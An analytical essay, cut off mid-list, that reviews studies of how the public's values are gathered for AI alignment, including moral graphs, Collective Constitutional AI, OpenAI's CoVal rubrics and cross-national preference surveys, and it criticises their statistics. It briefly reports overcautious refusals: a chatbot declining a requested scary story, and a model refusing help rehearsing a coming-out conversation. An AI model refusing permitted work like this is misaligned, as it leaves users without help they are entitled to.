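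In the standard version of PageRank, a card passes 85% of its score along its outgoing links, and the other 15% is shared equally among all cards. A card with no outgoing links shares its whole score equally. Call the scores r for adherence, g for growth and a for autonomy. Every card receives the same base amount, b = 0.15/3 + 0.85a/3. Then r = b, g = b + 0.85r and a = b + 0.85g. The scores must add up to 1, which gives:

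| Card | Incoming links | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Adherence | 0 | 0.18 |
| Faith-anchored personal growth | 1 | 0.34 |
| Informed Autonomy | 1 | 0.47 |

A simple count of links would leave the top two cards tied. PageRank puts autonomy first because it was chosen over a card that had been chosen over another. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by following a chain of referrals instead of holding a vote.

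But nobody in the example directly compared adherence with autonomy. The woman in the interview might accept conscience as a deeper form of faith and still reject autonomy as a replacement for obeying God. Different people may also have voted on the two links. The paper acknowledges that its method assumes judgments carry over from one link to the next, and says this seems to hold for at least one step.

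The ranking is meant to favor expertise without anyone choosing the experts. To test this, the researchers found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common card among them. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. It came from only 22% of those conversations, or about 13. The rest produced 19 other cards, so these women did not all express the same value. The woman who wrote "Religious Adherence" had also once thought she would choose an abortion.

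### What the participants endorsed

The sample matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation, and the median participant took 15 minutes. After merging, there were 85 cards and 100 links, with one small cycle (a set of links that led back to where it started). The results below come from the 2024 paper, except the one on clearer thinking, which comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report.

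| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Reached a values card | 97% |
| Said the merged card represented them well | 95% |
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their own card had a fair place in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Said the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

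People who began with slogans mostly did not resent a chatbot that kept asking what they meant. Those whose first answers sounded most ideological felt just as well represented as the others. Participants also rated the process more highly than similar groups rated two exercises modelled on Collective Constitutional AI, in which people vote on each other's statements.

The merged cards come closest to measuring shared values directly. About 485 people reached a card, so each of the 85 merged cards represented nearly six people on average, and 95% of people accepted the merged version. Either these people shared a value, or the cards were agreeable enough to suit almost anyone. Showing some participants a random stranger's card would help distinguish these explanations. If 90% accepted that too, the 95% acceptance rate would be only weak evidence of shared values.

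Another result strengthens this worry. Participants picked the cards they thought would be wise to apply to their chosen question. They picked 38.2% of the cards from interviews about that question and 38.3% of those from interviews about the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. But it also means that a card from an interview about homework or a riot suited the abortion question as well as one from an interview about abortion. Software had already selected cards similar to the participant's own, which would narrow any difference, but values specific to the abortion dispute should still have had some advantage.

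The 89% who called their card's place fair had seen it beside two neighbouring cards, one that other people judged wiser and one judged less wise. Later descriptions of this figure claim more. The paper's appendix presents it as the share of people who endorsed the winning card ahead of their own, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) says 89% agreed that both the process and the output were fair. Calling a placement fair is a weaker judgment than either, since a voter can accept that an election was fair and still prefer the candidate who lost.

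The evidence that the parties converged is also weaker than it sounds. The Meaning Alignment Institute says that Republicans and Democrats began with slightly different values but often agreed that a third was wiser. To confirm this, it searched for cases where a Republican had voted for one value, a Democrat had voted for another, and each judged the same third value wiser than their own. Each case requires only one person from each party, so among 500 people the search could find many cases even if most Republicans disagreed with most Democrats.

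A better test would compare the share of each party that accepted each link, but there were too few votes to do this. With three stories each, 500 people cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of 15 per link if all of them were on the 100 final links. If the public were evenly split about a link, 10 or more of 15 voters would still favour the proposed direction about 15% of the time. Dividing those 15 voters by party would leave only a few in each party.

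### Where the conflicts went

Klingefjord and colleagues list four ways in which their process deals with conflicts between values:

1. If one side of the conflict is a slogan, the interview looks for the value that led the person to adopt it, which may not conflict with anything.
2. If two values suit different contexts, the graph assigns each to its own context.
3. If the conflict remains, participants may agree on a third value that balances the two.
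4. If they do not, the graph leaves the conflict out and makes no recommendation, so the model has to use its discretion.

The paper says the last of these was needed only about 4% of the time. In the earlier report, 71 possible links had enough votes to consider, and the Institute dropped two of them because people disagreed about which value was wiser.

These figures cover only the conflicts that reached a vote, so two dropped links out of 71 can't be used to estimate how often Americans' values conflict. Before the vote, the interviews had replaced people's positions with cards, and GPT-4 had paired cards that seemed to be about the same underlying good. A card about protecting the fetus and a card about the girl's freedom might never be paired, because neither is a wiser version of the other. Participants also voted on stories close to their own concerns, so people with opposed concerns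 may have seen different stories.

The study excludes slogans partly by definition. If "abortion is murder" cannot count as a value, then a dispute over it cannot count as a conflict of values, however serious the dispute is. The study therefore found agreement about what remains once the slogans are removed. This is still a real finding, because participants could have rejected their cards or complained that the chatbot had missed the point. But it does not show that the original disagreement was an illusion.

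Participants were also judging how a chatbot should reply, not whether abortion is wrong, and people on opposite sides can agree on a reply for different reasons. This agreement is useful to a developer, who has to decide how the chatbot replies. But it may not extend to the next message. If the girl then asks where the nearest clinic is, a card about mentors will not settle whether ChatGPT should tell her.

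### Would the reverse story also persuade?

One of the published links runs from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", for cases where someone lacks motivation. To produce the story for this link, GPT-4 first wrote that both values were really about achievement and personal growth. It then wrote an explanation of why curiosity serves that end better, and rewrote the items on the discipline card in terms of curiosity. In the story, the narrator used to stick to routines and felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, with "no need for discipline or force". Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom.

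The story associates discipline with exhaustion and curiosity with joy. It is also about the narrator's own hobby, although the original question was about a boy's homework. A story favoring discipline would be just as easy to write. The narrator could chase every new interest, buy a telescope and get discouraged when the mathematics became difficult, until an hour of study each evening let them understand the night sky.

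Researchers could test the influence of the story by showing half the voters the original and half a reversed version of the same length and tone. These figures are invented to show how the results would read:

| Say "wiser" after the original | Say "wiser" after the reverse | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | Voters consistently judge curiosity wiser |
| 80% | 60% | Voters lean towards curiosity, but the story has a strong effect |
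| 80% | 80% | Voters approve of whichever change the story describes |

A third group could compare the two cards without any story, which would show whether people reach the same judgment unaided. Neither the Institute's report nor the 2024 paper gives results from such a control. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, and that it is unclear how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the generated stories with changes of mind that participants describe in the interviews.

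Without the control, the near-absence of cycles in the graph is also hard to interpret. If GPT-4 consistently favours curiosity over discipline, and participants accept most of what they read, the graph will look coherent whatever the participants believe.

The interviews carry a similar risk. Edelman and colleagues warn that systems which record values as free text "can take their own suggestions to be proof of the users' values". In a long conversation, it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what they merely accepted. They argue that a structured format such as the values card is more robust because it filters out slogans and requires criteria that matter in themselves. But the format does not stop the interviewer from suggesting those criteria. In the abortion interview, the chatbot told the woman that she seemed to value "the process of maturation and reflection".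 Models newer than GPT-4 might keep better track of what a person said first, but they might also write more persuasive stories.

### How well can a language model read someone's values?

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) compared a language model's reading of people's values with their own answers to a standard questionnaire. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with an AI companion over several weeks about work, friends and hobbies. The companion's instructions did not mention values. Participants completed the 57-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, which covers 19 narrower values. A language model then read each person's chats and filled in the same questionnaire on their behalf.

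The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.58. On the questionnaire's six-point scale, the model matched the person's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two sets of random answers would come within one point 44% of the time. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the 19 values averaged about 0.25, ranging from 0.48 for humility to 0.01 for independent thought.

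The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. If GPT-4 shared that tendency, it could have shifted both the cards and the stories towards personal conscience and away from religious obedience. The study does not test this, but the possibility makes the control with reversed stories more important.

When participants saw charts of their own questionnaire answers and the model's ratings without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 thought their own answers represented them better. Some of the five who chose the model's chart had a good reason, such as having misread questions that the model had understood. But fluent explanations also swayed people. One man had rated the importance of his country's security 5, while the model rated it 2 because the subject had never come up. After reading the model's explanation, he decided the model was right and he just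 doesn't think about the matter.

In another part of the study, the model answered questions in each participant's voice, and participants rated how much the answers sounded like them. Answers based on the person's own chats scored about 4.8 or higher out of 6. Answers based on randomly chosen values averaged between 3.3 and 3.7, and some people gave them middling marks because they were pleasant and general. So people can recognise themselves, but we should expect them to give a values card some approval even when it is wrong.

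These conversations were casual, whereas an interviewer can ask about values directly and the person can correct the interviewer, which ought to improve accuracy. Yun and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbot interviewers can reduce social desirability bias, though they may make people uncomfortable by probing too hard. Klingefjord and colleagues report no direct test of the moral graph's interviews, which would have the same people talk to two different models, or to a model and a trained human interviewer, and check whether both conversations produced the same card.

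### Untested limits

The 2024 paper acknowledges several other gaps. Its method offers some protection against people who repeat a slogan without much thought, but it was not tested against people who lie to influence the result. The method also cannot resolve conflicts that are really about who holds power, where one side must lose. According to the paper, these would probably appear as cycles, and could be handled by voting or by giving different groups different models. The paper also notes that a value suited to a human adviser may not suit an AI, for instance in therapy.

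Participants also had not used a chatbot trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned a follow-up project to train an open model on synthetic data and have paid workers evaluate it, but the project's brief final report gives no results.

All 500 participants were American. In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute hoped to run the process worldwide with 100 questions instead of three, at a cost of about $50,000 for participants and computing. No repeat outside the United States appears to have been published. The Institute's list of posts, which runs into 2026, includes none, and Edelman and colleagues still consider it an open question whether the method can capture the values of larger and more diverse populations. The Institute's *Research Applications* lists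 a large "synthetic" moral graph as work in progress, but data that a language model generates cannot show whether people in other countries would make the same judgments as Americans.

There is reason to doubt that they would. The published examples shift from discipline to curiosity and from religious adherence to personal conscience. In Schwartz's terms, both shifts are away from conformity and tradition and towards self-direction. One of the main ways countries differ is in how much weight people give to obedience and independence. Pakistanis, for example, have come to value obedience in children more in recent decades, and many of them might conclude from the story about astronomy that the narrator had become less wise.

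## Do people agree on how AI should behave?

Interviewing people about their values takes time, so other projects have asked the public more directly how a chatbot should behave, by having people vote on rules, rank answers, or write down what a good answer should contain. People agree widely about general rules but much less about which particular answers are better. In two of the best-known projects, the researchers left conflicting material out of the final list.

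### Voting on rules for a chatbot

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into AI, asked 1,002 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, a grader model picks which of two draft answers better fits a written principle. Developers then train the chatbot on these choices, much as they would on human ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the public's principles were collected.

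Participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and off-topic statements, which left 275.

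To choose among these, they used bridging, which favours statements that win support from groups that usually disagree over those with the most votes overall. Software placed participants on a map so that people who had voted alike were close together, and then divided the map into two groups. Each statement's score was the proportion of the first group who agreed with it multiplied by the proportion of the second group who did. This invented example has 800 people in one group and 200 in the other:

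| Statement | Support in larger group | Support in smaller group | Support overall | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 50% | 88% | 0.49 |
| B | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

Statement A would win a simple vote, but B has the higher bridging score because A divides the smaller group.

The cut-off for the constitution was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in each group. A statement with less than 72% support in either group could not pass. Fewer than half of the 275 statements passed, and merging similar ones left 75 principles.

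The number of winning statements doesn't measure how much people agreed, because the researchers chose the cut-off to produce 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. Many of the losing statements were popular too. The median score was 0.70, equivalent to about 84% support in each group. Votes were also generally lopsided. On a scale from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (an even split), the median statement scored 0.25, which is a vote of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passed.

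These participants agreed on most of the statements, but the researchers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. The two groups were also based on how participants voted and may not match political parties. Huang and colleagues did not break the votes down by demographic group, so the exercise cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats agreed.

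### What the winning principles leave open

Many of the winning principles are vague instructions for the grader model to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", or the one that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". People who disagree about what a chatbot should tell a Christian girl considering an abortion will also disagree about which reply has the most good qualities. Some principles are more useful, such as asking for clarification when a question is unclear and not showing users how to harm themselves.

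OpenAI sets a stricter standard for the rules in its Model Spec. Under this standard, one reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. OpenAI also wants the Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language".

The agreeable language hid disagreement about which values should take priority. The two groups split over a statement that AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and over another that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither statement made it into the constitution, which has separate principles in favour of the common good and human autonomy. Participants supported each of these principles on its own but divided over statements that ranked one above the other. Ratings and rankings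 of Schwartz's values can differ in the same way.

The researchers wrote both divisive statements themselves, as part of the opening set. They labelled eight of the opening statements, including these two, as potentially controversial. Only one of the eight, which opposed endorsing conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart in the constitution. The remaining five called for AI to do things such as support democracy, protect free speech even when it is offensive, and prioritise marginalised communities. A constitution that contains only what both groups support therefore gives the chatbot little guidance on the questions that divide them.

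Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it, and that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. As a result, a chatbot whose constitution included a principle favouring the "least scary" response refused a request for a very scary story about death. An otherwise identical chatbot trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote the story. Some people who voted for the "least scary" principle may have wanted AI not to frighten or threaten anyone, but still been happy for it to write horror fiction on request.

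Principles that both groups supported also did not make the chatbot politically balanced. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the chatbot's answers to opinion polls were slightly closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives', as were those of the chatbot trained on Anthropic's own principles.

### Agreement with a document

Two years later OpenAI tested whether people's judgments matched its Model Spec (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about how an AI should behave. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, three of which reflected different opinions about how best to reply. OpenAI then gave the Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, and had it rank the same answers.

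On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on prompts about fairness, objectivity, expressing uncertainty and not overstepping. Disagreement was concentrated in prompts involving political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This figure compares people with a document, so it leaves open how much they agreed with one another. Suppose participants compare answers two at a time, and on average 80% of them side with the model. Two random participants could then agree with each other anywhere from 68% to 100% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is distributed:

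| Where people disagree with the model | Agreement with the model | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| On every comparison, 20% of people disagree with it | 80% | 68% |
| On 60% of comparisons nobody does, and on the rest half do | 80% | 80% |
| On 80% of comparisons nobody does, and on the rest everyone does | 80% | 100% |

The first row cannot fully explain the results, because agreement varied by topic. But on sexual content, for instance, the public could be either united against the Spec or divided. OpenAI needs to know which, because it could change the Spec to suit a united public, while any default would displease many people in a divided one. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements with one another for future research.

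The 80% may reflect the model as well as the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences, which may partly explain why it ranked answers as people did. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without seeing the Spec.

The participants were not typical of the world's population either, since all of them could read English and about a third lived in the United States. They also judged each prompt in isolation. Someone who preferred a sexually explicit answer did not have to consider children's safety, which OpenAI would have to weigh before allowing such answers by default. OpenAI used the results to propose changes to the Spec, and adopted some of them after an internal review. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

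### Criteria from the crowd

Rankings show which answer people prefer but not why. The same participants also judged written criteria for each prompt, and OpenAI released the criteria and ratings in January 2026 as a dataset called *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). After ranking the four answers, each person saw six criteria that an answer might meet. They rated each criterion from −10 (the chatbot should avoid it) to 10 (the chatbot should do it), and could also write and rate their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

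The researchers scored answers using rubrics, each made up of the criteria for one prompt. For each criterion it meets, an answer gets the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. For example, a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average adds 5 × 2 = 10 points, while one that a single person wrote and rated 9 adds 9 points. The total is then divided by the highest possible score.

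A criterion from one person can therefore count for almost as much as one with moderate support from 16 people. Participants never saw one another's criteria, so nobody knows how many others would have endorsed them. This makes CoVal a poor measure of how widely people share the reasons they wrote themselves, though it is a good record of the reasons people give.

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank three new answers to each of up to 20 prompts, drawn from 140 of the original prompts. Of these people, 685 had taken part in the first study and 297 were new. When people preferred one answer to another, they chose the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. This held for both returning and new participants, so the criteria predicted the choices of people who had not written any about as well as the choices of those who had.

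The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings into a single order for each prompt. The scores matched this order for about 75% of pairs of answers.

Both figures can be right, because the crowd's order doesn't show how many people disagree with it. For example, raters might split 70–30 on each of four pairs of answers. If the scores favour the more popular answer in three pairs and the less popular one in the fourth, they match the crowd's order in three of the four pairs, or 75%. But they match only 70% of individual choices in the first three pairs and 30% in the fourth, which averages to 60%.

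In this example, no single ordering could match more than 70% of individual choices, because 30% of raters disagree with the majority on every choice. The scores match 60%, halfway between a coin toss (50%) and the best possible result. Two raters picked at random would make the same choice 58% of the time.

That is only a rough guide to how much the real participants agreed. Hitzig and colleagues calculated agreement from every pair of people who had judged the same two answers, but they show it as a dotted line on a chart without stating the number. If it is near 58%, people agreed on these answers only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. A developer who reported only the 75% would overstate how much people agreed.

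The test was also easier in one respect than the disputes that matter most. The three new answers were all versions of one that the crowd had already ranked first, so they differed little in viewpoint. One was the original, another was rewritten to incorporate criteria from the rubric, and the third was rewritten for general helpfulness and clarity.

On the original four answers, which reflected different viewpoints, the scores matched the crowd's order only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the later 75%. The original answers had more widely spaced scores, which should have made people's choices easier to predict, but each original prompt had only about 17 participants, so the crowd's order may have been less reliable. Still, the lower figure is what we would expect if rubrics work less well when people want the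 chatbot to take different sides.

### Four criteria that fit together

CoVal comes in two versions. The full version keeps all usable criteria, including those that conflict. The core version has up to four per prompt. To make it, the researchers used language models and human review to rewrite every criterion as something the chatbot should do, merge duplicates, and pick the highest-rated criteria that didn't conflict.

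The agreement within the core rubrics is therefore partly a result of how they are constructed. If half the participants want a chatbot to take a stance and the other half want it to stay balanced, a core rubric can include at most one of these wishes. A reader who sees only the four remaining criteria may conclude that people mostly want the same things.

One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. This table shows what became of seven criteria from the full version:

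| Criterion in the full version | Average rating | In the core version? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about the legal risks of discrimination | Positive | Yes |
| Point out the business advantages of women leaders | Positive | Yes |
| Avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes | Positive | Yes, but as "challenge" them |
| Encourage advertising jobs for men only | Negative | Yes, as something not to do |
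| State a clear moral objection | Positive | No |
| Keep a neutral tone without scolding | Positive | No |
| Help the manager as long as the advice is legal | Negative | No |

Participants agreed on a substantive point: they did not want the chatbot to help. But the list also includes a moral objection and a neutral tone. A careful writer might manage both, though many people who want one would dislike an answer that emphasised the other. The core rubric requires neither, so a stern reply and a businesslike one could both get full marks. Either criterion may have been left out because of a conflict or because others were rated higher.

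The core rubric also strengthens one of the requests, from not repeating a stereotype about women's temperament to challenging it. An answthat doesn't mention temperament would do the first but not the second. Another participant had asked for examples of successful women to dispel outdated ideas, and the stronger wording may come from merging the two requests.

Another prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. On average, participants gave positive ratings to limiting the answer to economics, to including Islamic context and to pointing out patriarchal power and its drawbacks for women. Under the core rubric, a response should have a neutral tone, cite economic advantages, use simple analogies and mention how polygyny affects gender equality. The rubric leaves out Islamic context. Mentioning equality conflicts with limiting the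 answer to economics, but a single sentence could be enough, and the rubric does not specify whether it should describe benefits or harms.

Core rubrics can also include one side of a dispute. In a third prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One core criterion requires a neutral tone without personal opinions. Another requires affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which the parent may not believe. It is hard to see how a chatbot could do both. Countries have also moved further apart on homosexuality than on any other issue in the World Values Survey, so the second criterion would be unpopular in much of the world. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core rubrics often reflect the dominant perspectives among their participants.

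Shortening the rubrics had little effect on the scores. In the follow-up study, the full and core versions put answers in the same order about 90% of the time, and the core version matched the crowd slightly more often, at 76%. So a short, harmonious rubric can predict the crowd's average ranking about as well as a long, conflicting one. That makes it practical for training or testing a model, but it doesn't serve people in the minority any better.

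### What people choose when answers differ more

When people choose between AI replies, their choices can reveal disagreement only about the replies they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If a model offers only secular replies, everyone has to pick one of those, and their choices don't show this disagreement.

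The researchers, most of them at Meta, wrote answers that differed more. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday prompts on topics such as travel and writing. For each prompt, people chose among four answers. Two took opposite sides on some dimension of values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama model. Most prompts used the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's map, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression.

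In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the balanced position, but each combination of values had many people who clearly leaned towards it. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, almost all the models' answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people had scores in the range the models covered.

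Some of the spread among people must be chance. Each person saw 20 prompts, and about 14 of them concerned the map, around seven per axis. With so few choices, someone who picked at random among the three written answers would appear to lean noticeably to one side about a third of the time. The researchers also designed the answers to differ on the axes that best separate countries, so the study was more likely to find disagreement than one using ordinary chatbot replies. The Polis exercise, by contrast, selected for agreement.

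But much of the data that developers use consists of ratings of ordinary model outputs, which could suggest that people share secular values when nobody had offered them a traditional answer. In the study, on average, when one model wrote four answers, at least one leaned traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one leaned towards survival values 30% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

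The researchers used this second method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can count how often people choose the same answer. They cannot do this with PRISM, an earlier international dataset, because it had only one person per prompt.

The Collective Intelligence Project has surveyed a wider range of countries about rules for AI. Its Global Dialogues put questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. Agreement depended heavily on the question:

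| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Worry about children's emotional dependency on AI | 87.4% |
| See AI as a valuable educational tool for children | 80.7% |
| Would actively discourage children's attachment to AI | 73.1% |
| Find AI companions acceptable for lonely people | 54% |
| Find AI romantic partners acceptable | 17% |

People agree fairly well about children, and most do not accept AI romantic partners. But on companions for lonely adults, two random respondents would agree only about half the time, which is the lowest possible rate for a question with two answers. Both sides could want lonely people to be cared for and disagree about whether an AI companion helps.

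These are worldwide figures, so they cannot show whether countries agree. Support could be close to 73.1% everywhere, or nearly unanimous in some countries and evenly split in others. The Collective Intelligence Project describes one round as a stratified sample of 1,000 people from around 70 countries. That is an average of about 14 people per country, which is too few to compare countries.

### Five values in the Model Spec

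OpenAI's October 2026 version of the Model Spec is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The public would probably support all of these, because the constitution that Americans produced in 2023 includes principles that AI should be helpful, harmless, truthful, respectful of autonomy, and kind. But OpenAI's finding of 80% agreement is about an earlier version of the Spec, which participants had not read.

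Wording could matter most for faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI treats as the foundation of the others. Few people would object to OpenAI's description of it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America). But one of the opening statements in the Polis exercise was that AI should be obedient to the user, and nothing like it appears in the public's constitution.

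The new Spec uses a chain of command as well as shared values to settle conflicts. The chain sets out whose instructions take priority. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This order applies whether or not people share the five values.

The Spec also includes examples of how to apply its principles, which could show what the values mean in hard cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader how to handle difficult ones.

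## Does the agreement last when people say what they mean?

Americans who voted on rules for a chatbot supported truth and kindness, but people can support the same word and mean different things by it. Researchers have looked for such differences by asking people to describe good behaviour in their own words, to apply the same value to the same cases, or to give their examples and reasons.

### What 1,500 people asked for

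*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from the PRISM dataset. The answers came from English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, and the British and American samples matched the census. Respondents imagined giving an AI its core principles, and wrote two to five sentences on the traits it should always show and anything they did not want to see. Answers averaged 40 words.

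One researcher read all the answers and recorded which of about 50 values each one mentioned. The list came from a framework based on Schwartz's theory, with additions such as sounding human. She marked each mention as a request for the value, a request for its opposite, or mixed. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They differed most over what counted as helpfulness or customisation, so the figures for those values are especially rough.

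| Value | For | Mixed | Against | Share of respondents in favour | Controversy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0 |
| Kindness and support | 348 | 8 | 6 | 23% | 0.02 |
| Usefulness | 334 | 0 | 0 | 22% | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 | 22% | 0.01 |
| Keeping people safe | 319 | 10 | 0 | 21% | 0 |
| Customisation | 183 | 3 | 17 | 12% | 0.08 |
| Sounding human | 131 | 22 | 76 | 9% | 0.33 |
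| Guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 | 1% | 0.04 |

The controversy score is the smaller of the "for" and "against" counts, divided by all mentions of the value. It is 0 when nobody disagrees and 0.5 when people split evenly.

Only truthfulness was requested by at least a quarter of respondents. The low percentages for other values mostly show that people have different priorities, and give little evidence that they oppose one another's requests. This explanation fits the counts better than Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's conclusion that different people want different things. The ten most requested values received 3,139 requests and only 29 objections, 17 of them to customisation. Answers this short show what comes to mind first, and the researchers warn that people may leave out qualities they take for granted.

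The percentages also depend on how narrowly the list defines each category. It separated truthfulness, meaning reliance on accurate facts, from honesty, which 9% requested. People who asked for a "helpful" AI could count under either kindness or usefulness. A category combining kindness and usefulness would have included between 23% and 45% of respondents, depending on how many people asked for both.

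Two subjects did divide people. One was whether AI should sound human: of those who mentioned it, 57% wanted this and 33% rejected it. Supporters asked for warmth, natural conversation or emotional support, and one wanted "a false compassion" despite knowing that AI has no feelings. Opponents wanted AI to keep its distance, and a few feared it would replace human relationships. Two people picked at random from those who took a clear side would agree only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from an even split.

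Guardrails (rules and refusals meant to prevent harm) had more support, but their critics called them censorship. One person was frustrated when a model refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. These splits describe only the 15% of respondents who mentioned sounding human and the 11% who mentioned guardrails. Respondents who didn't mention these topics might be more evenly divided, or might not care.

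Letting users choose could settle much of the first dispute. One respondent wrote that AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", which would allow a warmer voice for people who want one. User choice would do less to settle the second, because a safety setting that terrorists can turn off would not reassure someone who worries that a chatbot will help them.

### Several kinds of truth

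Truthfulness got a controversy score of zero partly because hardly anyone would ask for an untruthful AI. People's explanations of what they meant by truthfulness are more useful evidence. Most gave only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who said more had different ideas about how an AI should decide what is true.

One of the conversations in PRISM shows where these ideas could lead. A user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the model's correct answers as propaganda. The table gives the main ideas of truthfulness that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found, with an invented example of what each might require in reply to that user:

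| What a truthful AI does | What it might tell the user |
|---|---|
| Presents all sides and lets users decide | The arguments for and against vaccination |
| Relies on experts and reputable sources | What health authorities have concluded, with citations |
| Relies on methods such as peer review | What the trials and later safety studies found |
| Admits uncertainty | Which possible risks remain poorly understood |
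| Says things that are unpopular | Claims that the authorities reject, if the evidence seems to favour them |

Some of these definitions are compatible. A single reply about vaccines could cite health authorities, describe the trials and admit what is still unknown. But one respondent wanted facts that were preferably "the consensus of groups of experts", while another wanted multiple worldviews represented "with equal weight", and a chatbot answering a question about vaccines can't do both. The paper doesn't report how many people held each view, and most respondents never defined truth, so we don't know how common incompatible definitions are.

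The figures for guardrails may also hide some of the conflict over truth. A person who wrote that AI should "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge" was asking for truth, and nobody in the sample asked for the opposite. That person disagrees with people who want the model to avoid offensive claims, but those people asked for politeness or safety.

Respondents were similarly united against an AI that tries to influence its users, with 265 objections to it and 12 requests for it. Some complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others of a "woke/liberal" one. Both groups want a neutral chatbot, but each might consider the other's version biased.

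Even people who agree on what truth is may not recognise it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims. Nine of those answers contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had preferred the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny and the models are now old, but the result shows how ratings from people who sincerely want the truth could train a model to be less accurate.

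### Twelve signs of respect

People may differ less when they apply a value to a specific case. Blair, Larson and Law (2024) tested this with the value of respect in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*. They recruited 21 people aged 18 to 39 at the University of Waterloo in Canada and showed them a simple computer game. Four agents each owned an orchard on a small grid scattered with apples and rubbish. One agent, coloured blue, earned rewards for picking apples but not for clearing rubbish.

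Participants watched examples of the blue agent's behaviour and explained whether each was respectful. A chatbot then guessed what their judgments were based on and suggested other things they might consider. Finally, everyone labelled the same 50 scenarios. The researchers had explained the game thoroughly so that differences would reflect people's opinions about respect rather than their assumptions about the rules.

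The explanations contained 12 features:

- whether the agent stayed in its own orchard
- how long it spent in other orchards
- whether it entered one while the owner was away
- whether it took other agents' apples
- whether it ate its own apples
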